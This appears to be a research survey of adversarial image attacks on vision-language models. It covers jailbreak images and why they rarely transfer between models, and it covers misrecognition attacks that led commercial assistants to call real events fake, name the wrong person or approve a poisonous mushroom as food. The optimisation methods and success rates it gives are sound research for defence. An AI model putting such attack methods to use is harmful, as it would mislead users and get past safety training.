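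Attacks that present a request as text in a picture need no hidden pattern or gradient. The model reads the words correctly but complies when it should refuse. Because it hasn't misperceived the image, non-robust features, superposition and the position of decision boundaries don't explain the failure. Mismatched generalisation offers a simple explanation, since a model that learned to refuse typed requests may not have learned to refuse the same words in a picture. These attacks succeed often, which suggests that an image can defeat safety training without being an adversarial example.

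Readable text can also cause misrecognition. If someone sticks a label with the word "dog" on a picture of a cat, CLIP may classify the picture as a dog. This is a mistake about the image's content, but not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the change is large and easy to see. Words in CLIP's training images often do describe the picture, so the error comes from a pattern that is useful in training but misleading here. Ilyas and colleagues explain adversarial examples in a similar way, but the patterns they describe are ones people can't see.

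### Cleaned images and robust encoders

If jailbreak images exploit the same fragile patterns as attacks on classifiers, removing those patterns should stop them. Qi and colleagues tried this with the purification defence DiffPure. MiniGPT-4 gave toxic answers to 34.8% of the prompts when shown an unaltered image, and to 53.6% when shown an attack image whose pixel values had been changed by at most 16/255. Cleaning the attack image reduced the share to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on how much noise DiffPure added. For attack images with no limit on the pixel changes, cleaning reduced the share from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, which is no higher than for the unaltered image.

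These images therefore depended on patterns that a diffusion model can erase, as do the protective perturbations that artists use. But the images were not designed to survive this cleaning. DiffPure had also looked strong as a defence for classifiers until researchers computed gradients through it, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adapted attacks could weaken it here too.

Bailey and colleagues tested whether random noise or JPEG compression would stop their images from making the model output the exact sentence. The most resistant attacks used a visible patch that had to work wherever it appeared in the picture. These patches contained recognisable shapes, including objects and text, which Bailey and colleagues suspect caused the effect. Some optimised images may therefore work partly through features that people can see, which blurs the distinction between hidden perturbations and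 readable content.

Another approach is to replace the encoder with a more robust one. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, describe a method called FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that attacked images produce nearly the same vectors as the originals did before fine-tuning. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big],$$

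where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ is the new one. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training with the label replaced by the original encoder's output, so it needs no labels or captions. Because the new encoder produces similar vectors for ordinary images, it can take the place of the old one in a VLM such as LLaVA.

As with classifiers, robustness reduces performance on unaltered images. *AdPO* reports that the drop is significant for VLMs with robust encoders, and proposes to reduce it by training the encoder inside a small VLM so that the model favours the description it gives of the clean image over the one it gives of the attacked image. The paper claims that this keeps performance on unaltered images almost intact.

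A robust encoder should make small perturbations less effective whether they are meant to cause misrecognition or a jailbreak, since both must pass through it. It offers less protection against a jailbreaker who can submit any image. Qi and colleagues point out that this limits adversarial training in general, because a jailbreak image does not have to look like an ordinary photograph and a defence trained on small perturbations may not cover it. One way to test whether the cause is shared would be to compare small jailbreak perturbations with readable requests on the same VLM, before and after replacing its encoder with a robust one. If the cause is shared, the new encoder should stop many of the perturbations but few of the readable requests.

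Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found that robust encoders can also be less accurate than standard ones on some images without adversarial perturbations. They tested 22 models, including six robust versions of CLIP, on such images. One set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 ordinary photographs that standard classifiers get wrong but people mostly get right. Another contains photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The robust versions of CLIP classified 34.17% of the first set and 31.6% of the second correctly. Standard CLIP did better on both sets, although it and the robust versions did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

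Jia and colleagues compared groups of models, so differences other than robust training may explain part of the gap. But the result fits earlier ones. Yin and colleagues, for example, found that adversarial training made a classifier less accurate on images with artificial fog. Robust CLIP's attention maps were smoother than those of standard CLIP but still shifted towards the misleading words. Training an encoder to resist small perturbations evidently does not train it to pick out the relevant parts of a picture. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders, did better on nearly all the difficult sets, which Jia and colleagues tentatively attribute to more varied training data.

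### Disturbing an answer and controlling it

Success rates for image attacks depend heavily on how success is defined. Liu and Lao separately measured whether the altered image changed the model's answer and whether the answer contained the content the attacker chose. They used seven target phrases, seven pictures and four small open VLMs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The user's questions were all harmless, such as requests to describe the picture, so the experiment tests control over the output rather than jailbreaking.

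| Model | Wording changed | Substantially different answer | Any trace of the target | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.907% | 2,205 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.952% | 735 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% | 1,470 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000% | 2,205 |
| All | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.756% | 6,615 |

The target phrase appeared word for word, or nearly so, in only two of the 6,615 answers. Liu and Lao describe the gap between disturbance and control as roughly ninetyfold. That matches the 66.4% figure, but the ratio is about 62 if one counts only substantially different answers, as they do at one point. The overall 66.4% mostly reflects how many of the pairs came from BLIP-2, which never changed its wording, whereas three other models changed theirs almost every time.

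Liu and Lao used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to produce the ratings in the second and third columns, and checked them against ratings from another, Claude Opus 4.7. The two sets of ratings agreed well on whether an answer contained the target, but this is a weaker check than a comparison with human ratings. In Liu and Lao's figures, traces of any kind were about as common on the four screenshots and documents (0.77% on average) as on the three photographs (0.74%). They nonetheless conclude that traces cluster on screenshots and documents, and both word-for-word cases did occur on screenshots.

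With full access to the weights, an image can control a model's answer precisely, at least when the answer is always the same. Bailey and colleagues optimised the final image directly and obtained an exact sentence 99% of the time with half of Liu and Lao's budget. Liu and Lao's low rate of control does not rule this out, because they built each attack in two stages. They first optimised an image for the target phrase, then used a separate network to turn it into faint noise on an ordinary photograph. The second stage lost much of the detail, so a target about a card number might come out as an account number.

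More flexible control is harder. Bailey and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA answer questions as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, which requires different but consistent answers to different questions. With the perturbation limited to 8/255, the model did so for 5% of the questions. The share rose to 40% at 32/255 and 85% with no limit.

BLIP-2's apparent immunity also has more than one possible explanation. It compresses each image into 32 vectors before the language model sees it, and Liu and Lao suggest that such compression may protect a model, or that their second stage may have removed whatever would have affected BLIP-2. They did not run the experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. Carlini and colleagues' results count against compression as a general defence, because their attack succeeded every time on MiniGPT-4, which uses the same kind of compressing module.

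Liu and Lao argue that published success rates of 60–80% often include attacks that disturbed the model's answer without controlling it. Their criticism is fair for studies that count any change in the answer, but it applies less to the early jailbreak experiments, in which Qi and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues had people check whether the model complied with harmful requests. Such compliance is a real failure of safety training even if the attacker did not choose the exact words.

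Whether an image appears to work on another model can also depend on how success is measured. Bailey and colleagues optimised one image on two VLMs together. It produced the exact target sentence 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on a third, although it did make the sentence more probable there. Qi and colleagues counted toxic answers of any kind, and found that an image built on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of such answers on LLaVA from 9.2% to 17.9%.

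## Tests of whether jailbreak images transfer

The first tests of jailbreak images on models not used to create them covered only a handful of vision-language models (VLMs) and gave mixed results. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs and found almost no transfer.

### Attacks on one model and on eight

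Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that share a design but differ in their image encoders, language models and training data. Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 of their own, built on newer language models. Many pairs of models share one part and differ in another, so the researchers could check whether a shared part helps an attack transfer.

The researchers optimised each image to make a set of harmful but useful answers more probable, then tested it on requests they had not used in the optimisation. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial language model, rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and of real use to the person asking). The researchers rescaled these ratings to 0–100%, so a score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not that 87.5% of the answers were harmful.

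The first attacks targeted 30 VLMs one at a time. Every image jailbroke the VLM it was trained against, and finding it took about as long whether or not the language model had received safety training. None of the images worked on any other VLM, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Changing the requests used to train the images, or starting the search from a photograph instead of noise, did not make them transfer.

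Safety training made no difference to transfer either. The images did no better on VLMs whose language models had never learned to refuse, which suggests that refusals were not the main obstacle. Instead, the pattern that influenced one language model seems to have had little effect on the next.

Attacks on classifiers transfer better when the attacker uses several surrogates, so Schaeffer and colleagues also built images on three ensembles of eight VLMs. Each image worked on all eight models in its ensemble but on no VLM outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, and the loss ended up just as low.

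### Exceptions among near-identical models

The researchers then tested transfer between VLMs that started from identical weights and differed in one detail of training, where transfer should be easiest. They attacked one model in each pair and tested the resulting images on the other.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Score without an attack | Score with the transferred image |
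|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Two training stages instead of one | not stated | no transfer |

On the attacked models, the score was about 87.5%. Only the result for extra training data is clear evidence of transfer. VLMs choose their words partly at random, so scores varied by about 10 points between runs even without an attack, and the rise after three passes could be noise. Targets trained for 1.25 or 1.5 passes were easier to attack, but the attack became less effective as training continued.

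The failure in the last row is the most informative because the encoder and the original language model were the same. Two-stage training, as used for LLaVA, first trains the projector alone, while one-stage training adjusts the projector and the language model together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to starting the projector from different weights. That change was enough to stop the attack. The language model also ends up with somewhat different weights because it adapts to a different projector, so the projector may not be the whole cause.

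Finally, they built images using ensembles of up to eight VLMs that closely resembled the target. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew, and with eight models the score came close to the maximum for every target except the two-stage VLM, on which no image worked. Transfer is therefore possible, but this attack requires near-copies of the target, which developers of commercial systems do not publish.

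### An earlier claim of success

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a contrary result from the same year. Niu and colleagues had built jailbreak images using three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported that the images transferred to four other open VLMs.

The two groups measured success differently. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense counted as a success. They did not report how often the VLMs complied without an attack. Their success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured across their own VLMs with ordinary images. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from one of the published examples without an image, it produced almost the same answer. Some of the images may still have transferred, but the success rate cannot show this without a baseline.

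### Models that read images and text as one sequence

In 2024, Javier Rando and colleagues independently obtained a second negative result, cited in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). They studied Chameleon, a family of models that turn an image into tokens and process them in the same sequence as the words. Their images made the attacked models give harmful information for 72.5% of prompts but transferred poorly.

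Chameleon has no projector joining a separate encoder to a finished language model, so differences between projectors cannot be the only reason that jailbreak images fail to transfer. Rando and colleagues also found that a defence trained only on text attacks worked against their images. Image and text attacks may therefore produce similar internal states just before a harmful answer. If so, the lack of transfer probably comes from how the image produces those states.

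### How much freedom an image leaves the attacker

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image jailbreak may have too many degrees of freedom. A well-known text attack searches over 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, which gives up to

$$160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104}$$

possible strings. Their images had 512 by 512 pixels and three colour channels, with 256 possible values for each, which gives

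$$256^{512\times512\times3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

possible images.

Suppose, for illustration, that one input in $10^{20}$ jailbreaks any given model by exploiting a quirk of that model alone. With $10^{104}$ possible strings, the expected number that work on eight models by coincidence is $10^{104}/10^{160}$, or effectively zero. A string that works on all eight must therefore exploit something they share, and a ninth model may share it too. There are so many possible images, however, that a vast number would still work on all eight models by coincidence. The search can find one of these, and it is no more likely to work on a ninth model than an image found by attacking a single model. This would explain why attacking eight VLMs at once was as easy as attacking one and did not improve transfer.

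The size of the space cannot be the full explanation, because attacks on classifiers also have an enormous number of images to choose from. With a budget of 8/255, each value in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can take up to 17 levels, so there are about $10^{185{,}000}$ possible altered copies. Nakkiran found perturbations in such a space that fool only one network, but he had to search for them deliberately. Ordinary attacks on classifiers tend to find patterns that other networks also use. A large space lets an attack rely on one model's quirks, but something else must explain why jailbreak attacks usually do.

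Researchers can test this conjecture. If the surplus of possible images is the problem, limiting which images the search may use should improve transfer more than adding unrelated models to the ensemble does.

### Two networks with the same function and different internal vectors

Gupta and colleagues propose a different explanation. They argue that attacks on the input itself (data-space attacks) can transfer between models, but attacks on a model's internal vectors (representation-space attacks) cannot, unless the two models' vectors are aligned.

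Their derivation uses a network that turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and reads its output from that vector with weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

A second network uses the same vectors rotated by a matrix $Q^{-1}$, and its readout weights $Q^\top w$ are rotated to match. The rotations cancel, so the second network computes the same function:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x).$$

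Any change to $x$ therefore has exactly the same effect on both. Stevinson and colleagues used similar algebra to show that two networks can have the same weaknesses even when their internal vectors differ.

The result is different if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal vector. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network's output becomes

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)+\delta\big) = f(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta),$$

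so it changes by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$ instead.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the first network has the internal vector $(2, 5)$ and the weights $(1, 0)$, so its output is 2. The second network has the same vector and weights rotated clockwise by a quarter turn, to $(5, -2)$ and $(0, -1)$, so its output is also 2. Adding $(-3, 0)$ to each network's internal vector lowers the first network's output to $-1$ but leaves the second's at 2, because the second network's first weight is 0.

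In general, the strongest attack on the first network with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ points along its weights, so $\delta = \epsilon w/\|w\|$. The transfer ratio is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$.

If the rotation is random, $Qw$ is equally likely to point in any direction, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of that vector's $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so $R^2$ averages $1/H$. The average size of $R$, ignoring its sign, is approximately

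$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly use vectors of 4,096 numbers. For $H = 4{,}096$, the formula gives about 0.012, so an attack that moves the first network's output by 10 moves the second's by about 0.12 on average. The second output is as likely to move away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The probability that the effect on the second network is at least a tenth as large as on the first is less than three in a billion.

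The algebra is sound, but it assumes that the two networks compute exactly the same function, in which case every data-space attack would transfer. The derivation therefore cannot explain why these attacks transfer between real networks, which compute different functions, or why they sometimes fail to transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

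### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet18 classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy from different random starting weights. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign 20 pictures of one class to another class. Pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on the other networks as on those used to build them. Perturbations of the vectors inside a network rarely worked on other networks, except sometimes at the first layer tested, and using up to seven networks to build them did not help.

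The pixel perturbations were probably very large. The max-norm budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.25 lets an attacker change each pixel by 64 brightness levels, and a budget of 1 lets them replace the picture. Some of the transfer may therefore have come from visible patterns that belong to the target class, so the test provides little evidence about small perturbations.

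The failure of internal vectors to transfer is also not very surprising, because nothing in training makes two separately trained networks use the same unit for the same purpose. Adding a vector from one network to the other is therefore close to adding it in a random direction. The result supports the theory about internal vectors but doesn't show whether it applies to images.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the vectors for the words of a request. They tested eight models in three groups. Models in the same group used vectors of the same length, so a soft prompt built on one would fit the others. Soft prompts that made the attacked model comply with harmful requests almost never did so on another model. But the attacks were unstable, and some runs had little effect even on the model they were built on.

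Gupta and colleagues also tested transfer between models whose internal representations were closely aligned. They fine-tuned one small Llama model on three different collections of text and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between the copies tested, often working as well as they did on the attacked model. For the same text, the cosine similarity between the internal vectors of any two copies was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models developed independently.

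Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models by how each one's vectors for different inputs relate to one another. Rotating all of one model's vectors doesn't change the score. Some pairs of independent models had CKA scores as high as 0.99 despite a cosine similarity near zero, as expected if one model's vectors were roughly a rotated version of the other's. But the formula Gupta and colleagues give omits the usual step of subtracting the average vector, so a large component common to all inputs could also produce a high score.

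These results fit the theory better than the classifier results do, because the related models differ in transfer as well as alignment. But related models also share most of their weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of aligned vectors from the effect of processing those vectors similarly.

### Text jailbreaks on the same kind of VLM

The theory predicts that text jailbreaks will transfer between VLMs even though image jailbreaks do not. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 16 Prismatic VLMs. They built each text attack on two models and measured its success on the other 14, with no image present.

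Success on the other VLMs ranged from 0 to 100%, sometimes for the same attack. It tended to be higher when the target used a language model from the same family as the attacked models. A shared image encoder made little or no difference, as expected, since the encoder had no image to process. In effect, this tested transfer between language models fine-tuned for use in VLMs.

The wide range shows that attacking the data does not guarantee transfer, and earlier work on text suggests the same. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that text jailbreaks built on open models worked on commercial ones, but Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Meade and colleagues titled *Universal adversarial triggers are not universal*.

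Text attacks often transferred between VLMs whose language models come from the same family, but image attacks did not transfer even when the two VLMs used the same language model. The difference must therefore lie largely in how each VLM converts pixels into input for its language model, a step that text bypasses. Image attacks also failed to transfer between one-stage and two-stage VLMs, which is consistent with this explanation.

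### Whether an image counts as a representation-space attack

Gupta and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because they are representation-space attacks. They count text as a VLM's data, because the language model at its core learned from text. An image reaches that language model only as vectors from the projector, so they liken it to a change in the model's internal state.

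This is an analogy, because pixels are input data. In the derivation, $x$ stands for everything the network receives, which for a VLM includes the image. Two VLMs that computed the same function would respond identically to every jailbreak image, even if their internal vectors differed. Taken literally, the theory predicts that image jailbreaks transfer.

The analogy works only if the network starts at the language model and the encoder and projector count as part of the attack. If two VLMs turn the same picture into vectors with different orientations, a picture built to give one language model a particular vector will give the other an unrelated one. This plausibly describes the Prismatic models. But classifiers also turn pixels into vectors that differ between networks, and pixel attacks still transfer between them. Misrecognition images often transfer between VLMs too, although they pass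 through the same encoders and projectors as jailbreak images, so passing through model-specific vectors cannot be enough to stop an attack from transferring.

The Chameleon results are also difficult to explain. Chameleon processes images as tokens alongside words, which by the same analogy would seem to make them data, yet jailbreak images transferred poorly there too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but they did not test models of this type.

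Gupta and colleagues discuss some image attacks on VLMs that have transferred. Some used visible content instead of a hidden pattern, some produced generally toxic answers instead of making the model follow harmful instructions, and some aimed at one particular output instead of working for every request. Gupta and colleagues don't know which of these differences matters. They suggest that an image meant to override a model's instructions for any request may depend especially on the details of one VLM, which would make it more like a representation-space attack. If so, whether an attack belongs to data space or representation space depends on what it has to achieve as well as on where it enters the model, and the original distinction between the two explains less.

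### Attacks made after the projector

The alignment explanation is also hard to reconcile with one of the paper's own results. To measure alignment, Gupta and colleagues passed 100 CIFAR-10 images through pairs of VLMs and compared the vectors at several points. No pair had similar vectors just after the projector, but pairs that shared a language model had highly similar vectors in its last layer.

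They then optimised the vectors just after the projector instead of the pixels, and the resulting attacks transferred to other VLMs. The paper's abstract attributes such transfer to the models' vectors being aligned at that point, but the measured vectors were dissimilar there, so the explanation as stated does not fit.

A small change to the argument may resolve the conflict. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal vector of a second network with readout weights $\tilde w$, its output changes by

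$$\tilde w\cdot\delta.$$

The network's own vector $\tilde\phi(x)$ does not appear in this expression. Transfer depends on whether the later part of the second network responds to $\delta$ as the first network does. In the derivation, the vectors and the weights rotate together, so similar vectors imply similar responses. But in a pair of VLMs, the projectors may produce quite different vectors for the same picture, while the language models that follow respond to any given vector in nearly the same way because they began with the same weights.

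On this reading, an attack made after the projector can transfer because it gives both language models the same vectors, while an attack on the pixels fails to transfer because two different projectors turn it into different vectors. Gupta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the projector, though they describe the language models' internal vectors as sufficiently aligned. The soft-prompt experiments are also consistent with this reading. Soft prompts enter a language model at the same point as an image's vectors, and they transferred between copies of one model but not between independent models.

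If this explanation is right, attacks made after the projector should transfer well between VLMs built on the same language model and poorly between VLMs built on unrelated ones. An experimenter could test the projector's role directly by training several projectors for one frozen language model. An attack made after the projector would then have to transfer, because the rest of the model is identical. If attacks on the pixels still failed to transfer between VLMs that also shared an image encoder, the projector would be the cause.

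Even that result would be only a partial explanation. Models whose projectors start from different weights still learn to describe ordinary pictures correctly, so the projectors must carry much of the same information about what a picture shows. Jailbreak images apparently rely on something that this training does not make the projectors share.

### How far the negative result reaches

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that images built on a single open VLM increased compliance with harmful requests on several other open VLMs and, by a smaller margin, on three commercial ones. If other groups reproduce this, the failure to transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found was due to the attacks they tried rather than a fixed property of VLMs. They acknowledged this possibility, writing that they did not claim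 that no transfer attacks against VLMs exist and that optimising the images differently might have changed their findings.

The size of the improvement should be interpreted cautiously, for the same reason as the claim by Niu and colleagues. Cui and colleagues did report baselines, and some of their target models complied with many requests before any attack. Part of the attack's success also remained when they used the accompanying text alone. However, the image still raised the success rate considerably on most of the open models, so weak safeguards and wording do not explain the whole effect.

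Even with the newer result, jailbreak images transfer less easily than ordinary attacks on classifiers. An untargeted attack built on one classifier often works on others without special effort to make it transfer. The standard way of building jailbreak images produced no transfer between the VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, unless the models were nearly identical. An explanation therefore has to account for why transfer is difficult without implying that it is impossible. If Cui and colleagues are right, the random-rotation argument is too strict, because it leaves almost no chance of a large effect on an unaligned model. The degrees-of-freedom conjecture fits their result better, since it allows for images that exploit something many VLMs share and predicts only that an ordinary search will seldom find them.

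## Misrecognition attacks on deployed systems

Making a VLM misrecognize an image is much easier than making it comply with requests it would normally refuse. Misrecognition attacks had some success on commercial systems as early as 2023, when Dong and colleagues used altered images that Bard, Google's chat assistant at the time, misdescribed 22% of the time, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). In 2025, Kai Hu and colleagues found that perturbations built on public CLIP models transfer to commercial VLMs. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues build on that finding to examine what a person who trusts the model could be led to believe. They chose a method that has been public since 2016 so that their results would give a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

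### What a simple attack achieved

The attacker picks a target, which is a picture $x_t$ of whatever the model should perceive, and alters the original picture $x$ until several public encoders give the two similar vectors:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(g_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(x_t)\big).$$

Here $g_1,\dots,g_k$ are the encoders of CLIP models. The target can also be a phrase, because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space. The attack uses no language model. Most tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

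In one test, Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events to match the phrase "fake news". They asked six models five times each whether the pictures were authentic, and counted an answer as a success if it called the event fake. In another test, they altered a photograph of each of ten public figures to match each of the other nine, which gave 90 images.

| Model | Called the event fake (40 answers) | Named the intended person (90 images) | Did not name the true person (90 images) |
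|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |

The second test excludes GPT-5.4 and Claude because they decline to identify people in pictures. Zhang and colleagues write that the historical photographs fooled every model except Claude in most cases, but their table shows that Qwen was fooled in 19 of 40 answers, or 47.5%.

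The historical test is the weaker of the two. A single photograph accounts for an eighth of each score, another language model (GPT-4o-mini) graded the answers, and the table omits scores for the unaltered photographs. It is also unclear what counts as an error, because the altered pictures really had been tampered with and models can sometimes tell. Three of the assistants were shown an original picture beside its altered copy and asked which one someone had manipulated. All three picked the altered copy and mentioned visible noise. A model that calls a photograph of the moon landing "altered" may therefore be responding to the noise as well as to the planted idea. Adding random noise of the same size to the photographs would show how much of the effect comes from each.

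The identity test doesn't have this problem, since visible noise alone wouldn't lead a model to name one particular wrong person. Even Gemini's 22% is far above chance, because the model could have named anyone. The gap between the last two columns resembles the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on classifiers. At a budget of 4/255, almost no images produced the intended name.

Attacks with less precise aims need smaller changes to the image. Shown an Apple Watch and a cheaper rival, all six models preferred the Apple Watch. When the Apple Watch picture was altered, with a perturbation of 4/255, to match a toy watch made of sweets, most of the models switched to the rival, although the caption of the published example says all of them did. The attacker only had to make one product look worse than the other, which many different errors would have achieved. The consequences can be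 more serious than a bad purchase. In one demonstration, Grok approved a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, as food because its picture had been altered to match an edible species.

### Where the attack struggles

Text in an image gives some protection against these attacks. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, presumably because the models used the article's text. Perturbing the text as well made the attack work on some models, but asking what the article said still produced the right name. Attacks on pictures of medicine packets needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. Long answers can also reveal an attack, because the model's explanation may mention an object that the user cannot see in the picture.

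The researchers picked the source and target pictures by hand, and some combinations work better than others. In the identity test, attacks succeeded more often between people of the same gender, and attempts to get a man identified as a woman succeeded least often, at 23%. With only ten people in the test, the difference could be due to pose or lighting rather than gender. Because the pictures were hand-picked, the rates are a poor estimate of how often a random picture would fool a model. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call them lower bounds on a real attacker's success, since an attacker can try several versions in private and publish the one that works.

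### Larger tests and newer models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, paired 1,000 photographs from an earlier competition with 1,000 randomly chosen target photographs. They asked each model to briefly describe the altered photograph and its target, then used GPT-4o to score how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a score of at least 0.5 as success, meaning roughly that the descriptions shared a main subject. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice that of Zhang and colleagues. They tested the last five models in the table, which are the newest, in August 2026.

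| Model | Best earlier attack tried | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is at most 1.6 points. The GPT-5.6 models were somewhat harder to fool than their predecessors, and Claude Opus 5 was slightly harder to fool than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was no harder to fool than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude was among the easiest models to fool in this test, although it was the hardest to fool with the historical photographs. The two tests used different versions and budgets, but the contrast suggests that Claude's low score in the earlier test came from caution about calling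 famous events fake rather than from better vision.

Automatic grading is less of a concern in this test than in the historical one. Two older attacks in the comparison succeeded less than 1% of the time on each commercial model they were tried on, so the grading rarely counts descriptions of unrelated pictures as similar. Those failures also show that attacks don't reliably transfer to commercial models. On the same pictures and models, average success rates ranged from 0.1% to 75% depending on the method.

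Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. In its full title, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Jia and colleagues ran that attack on six newer commercial models, it succeeded 22% to 54% of the time. The newer models may be more robust, or the two tests may have defined success differently. Rates also vary with the sample, even within one paper. Jia and colleagues' new attack averaged 75.0% across the six models on all 1,000 pairs and 85.5% on a subset of 100. Two earlier attacks also did about ten points better on the subset, so its pairs were probably easier.

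*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying those models beforehand, and up to 97% with a limited number of queries. The small difference between these maximums suggests that an attacker gains little from query access to the target.

### Why safety training does not prevent misrecognition

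Safety training teaches a model how to respond to what it perceives. If a model mistakes a death cap for an oyster mushroom and describes it as safe to eat, its answer is helpful and honest given what it perceives, so it has no reason to refuse. Zhang and colleagues point out that such attacks depend on good safety training, because a false claim from a model with no reputation for honesty would persuade nobody. Rules about what a picture may show have the same weakness, since the model applies them to what it perceives. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for several content filters.

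One way to find the limit of a misrecognition attack is to imagine an attacker who can show the model one picture and the user another. No misrecognition attack can do more than this attacker could. If someone asks a model with access to the news who died today, no picture will make it name a living celebrity, because no picture makes that an honest answer. But the attacker could show the user a picture containing a headline about a death, show the model a version with a celebrity's face in place of the headline, and have the model asked only who this is. The model would then name the celebrity without claiming that anyone had died.

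Detecting the perturbation does not correct the misrecognition. The three assistants that identified the altered copy had also described it and the original, shown side by side, as pictures of two different people. They detected the noise but did not attribute the apparent difference to it.

### Why these attacks transfer when jailbreak images mostly do not

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) identifies two conditions for an attack built on an encoder to transfer to a target model. The perturbation must change the vectors that the target's own encoder produces, and this change must pass through the projector and language model to alter the answer.

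Misrecognition attacks meet the second condition almost automatically. Developers train a VLM to describe whatever its encoder represents, so a vector that represents a truck leads the model to describe a truck. A jailbreak image, by contrast, needs a vector that makes the language model act against its training, and developers have no reason to make different models respond to such a vector in the same way.

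The first condition looks harder to meet, because two separately trained encoders can represent the same picture with quite different numbers. But the attacker doesn't have to know those numbers. Suppose that the target's encoder produces the surrogate's vectors rotated by a matrix $Q$. Rotation preserves distances, so

$$\|Qg(x+\delta)-Qg(x_t)\|_2=\|g(x+\delta)-g(x_t)\|_2.$$

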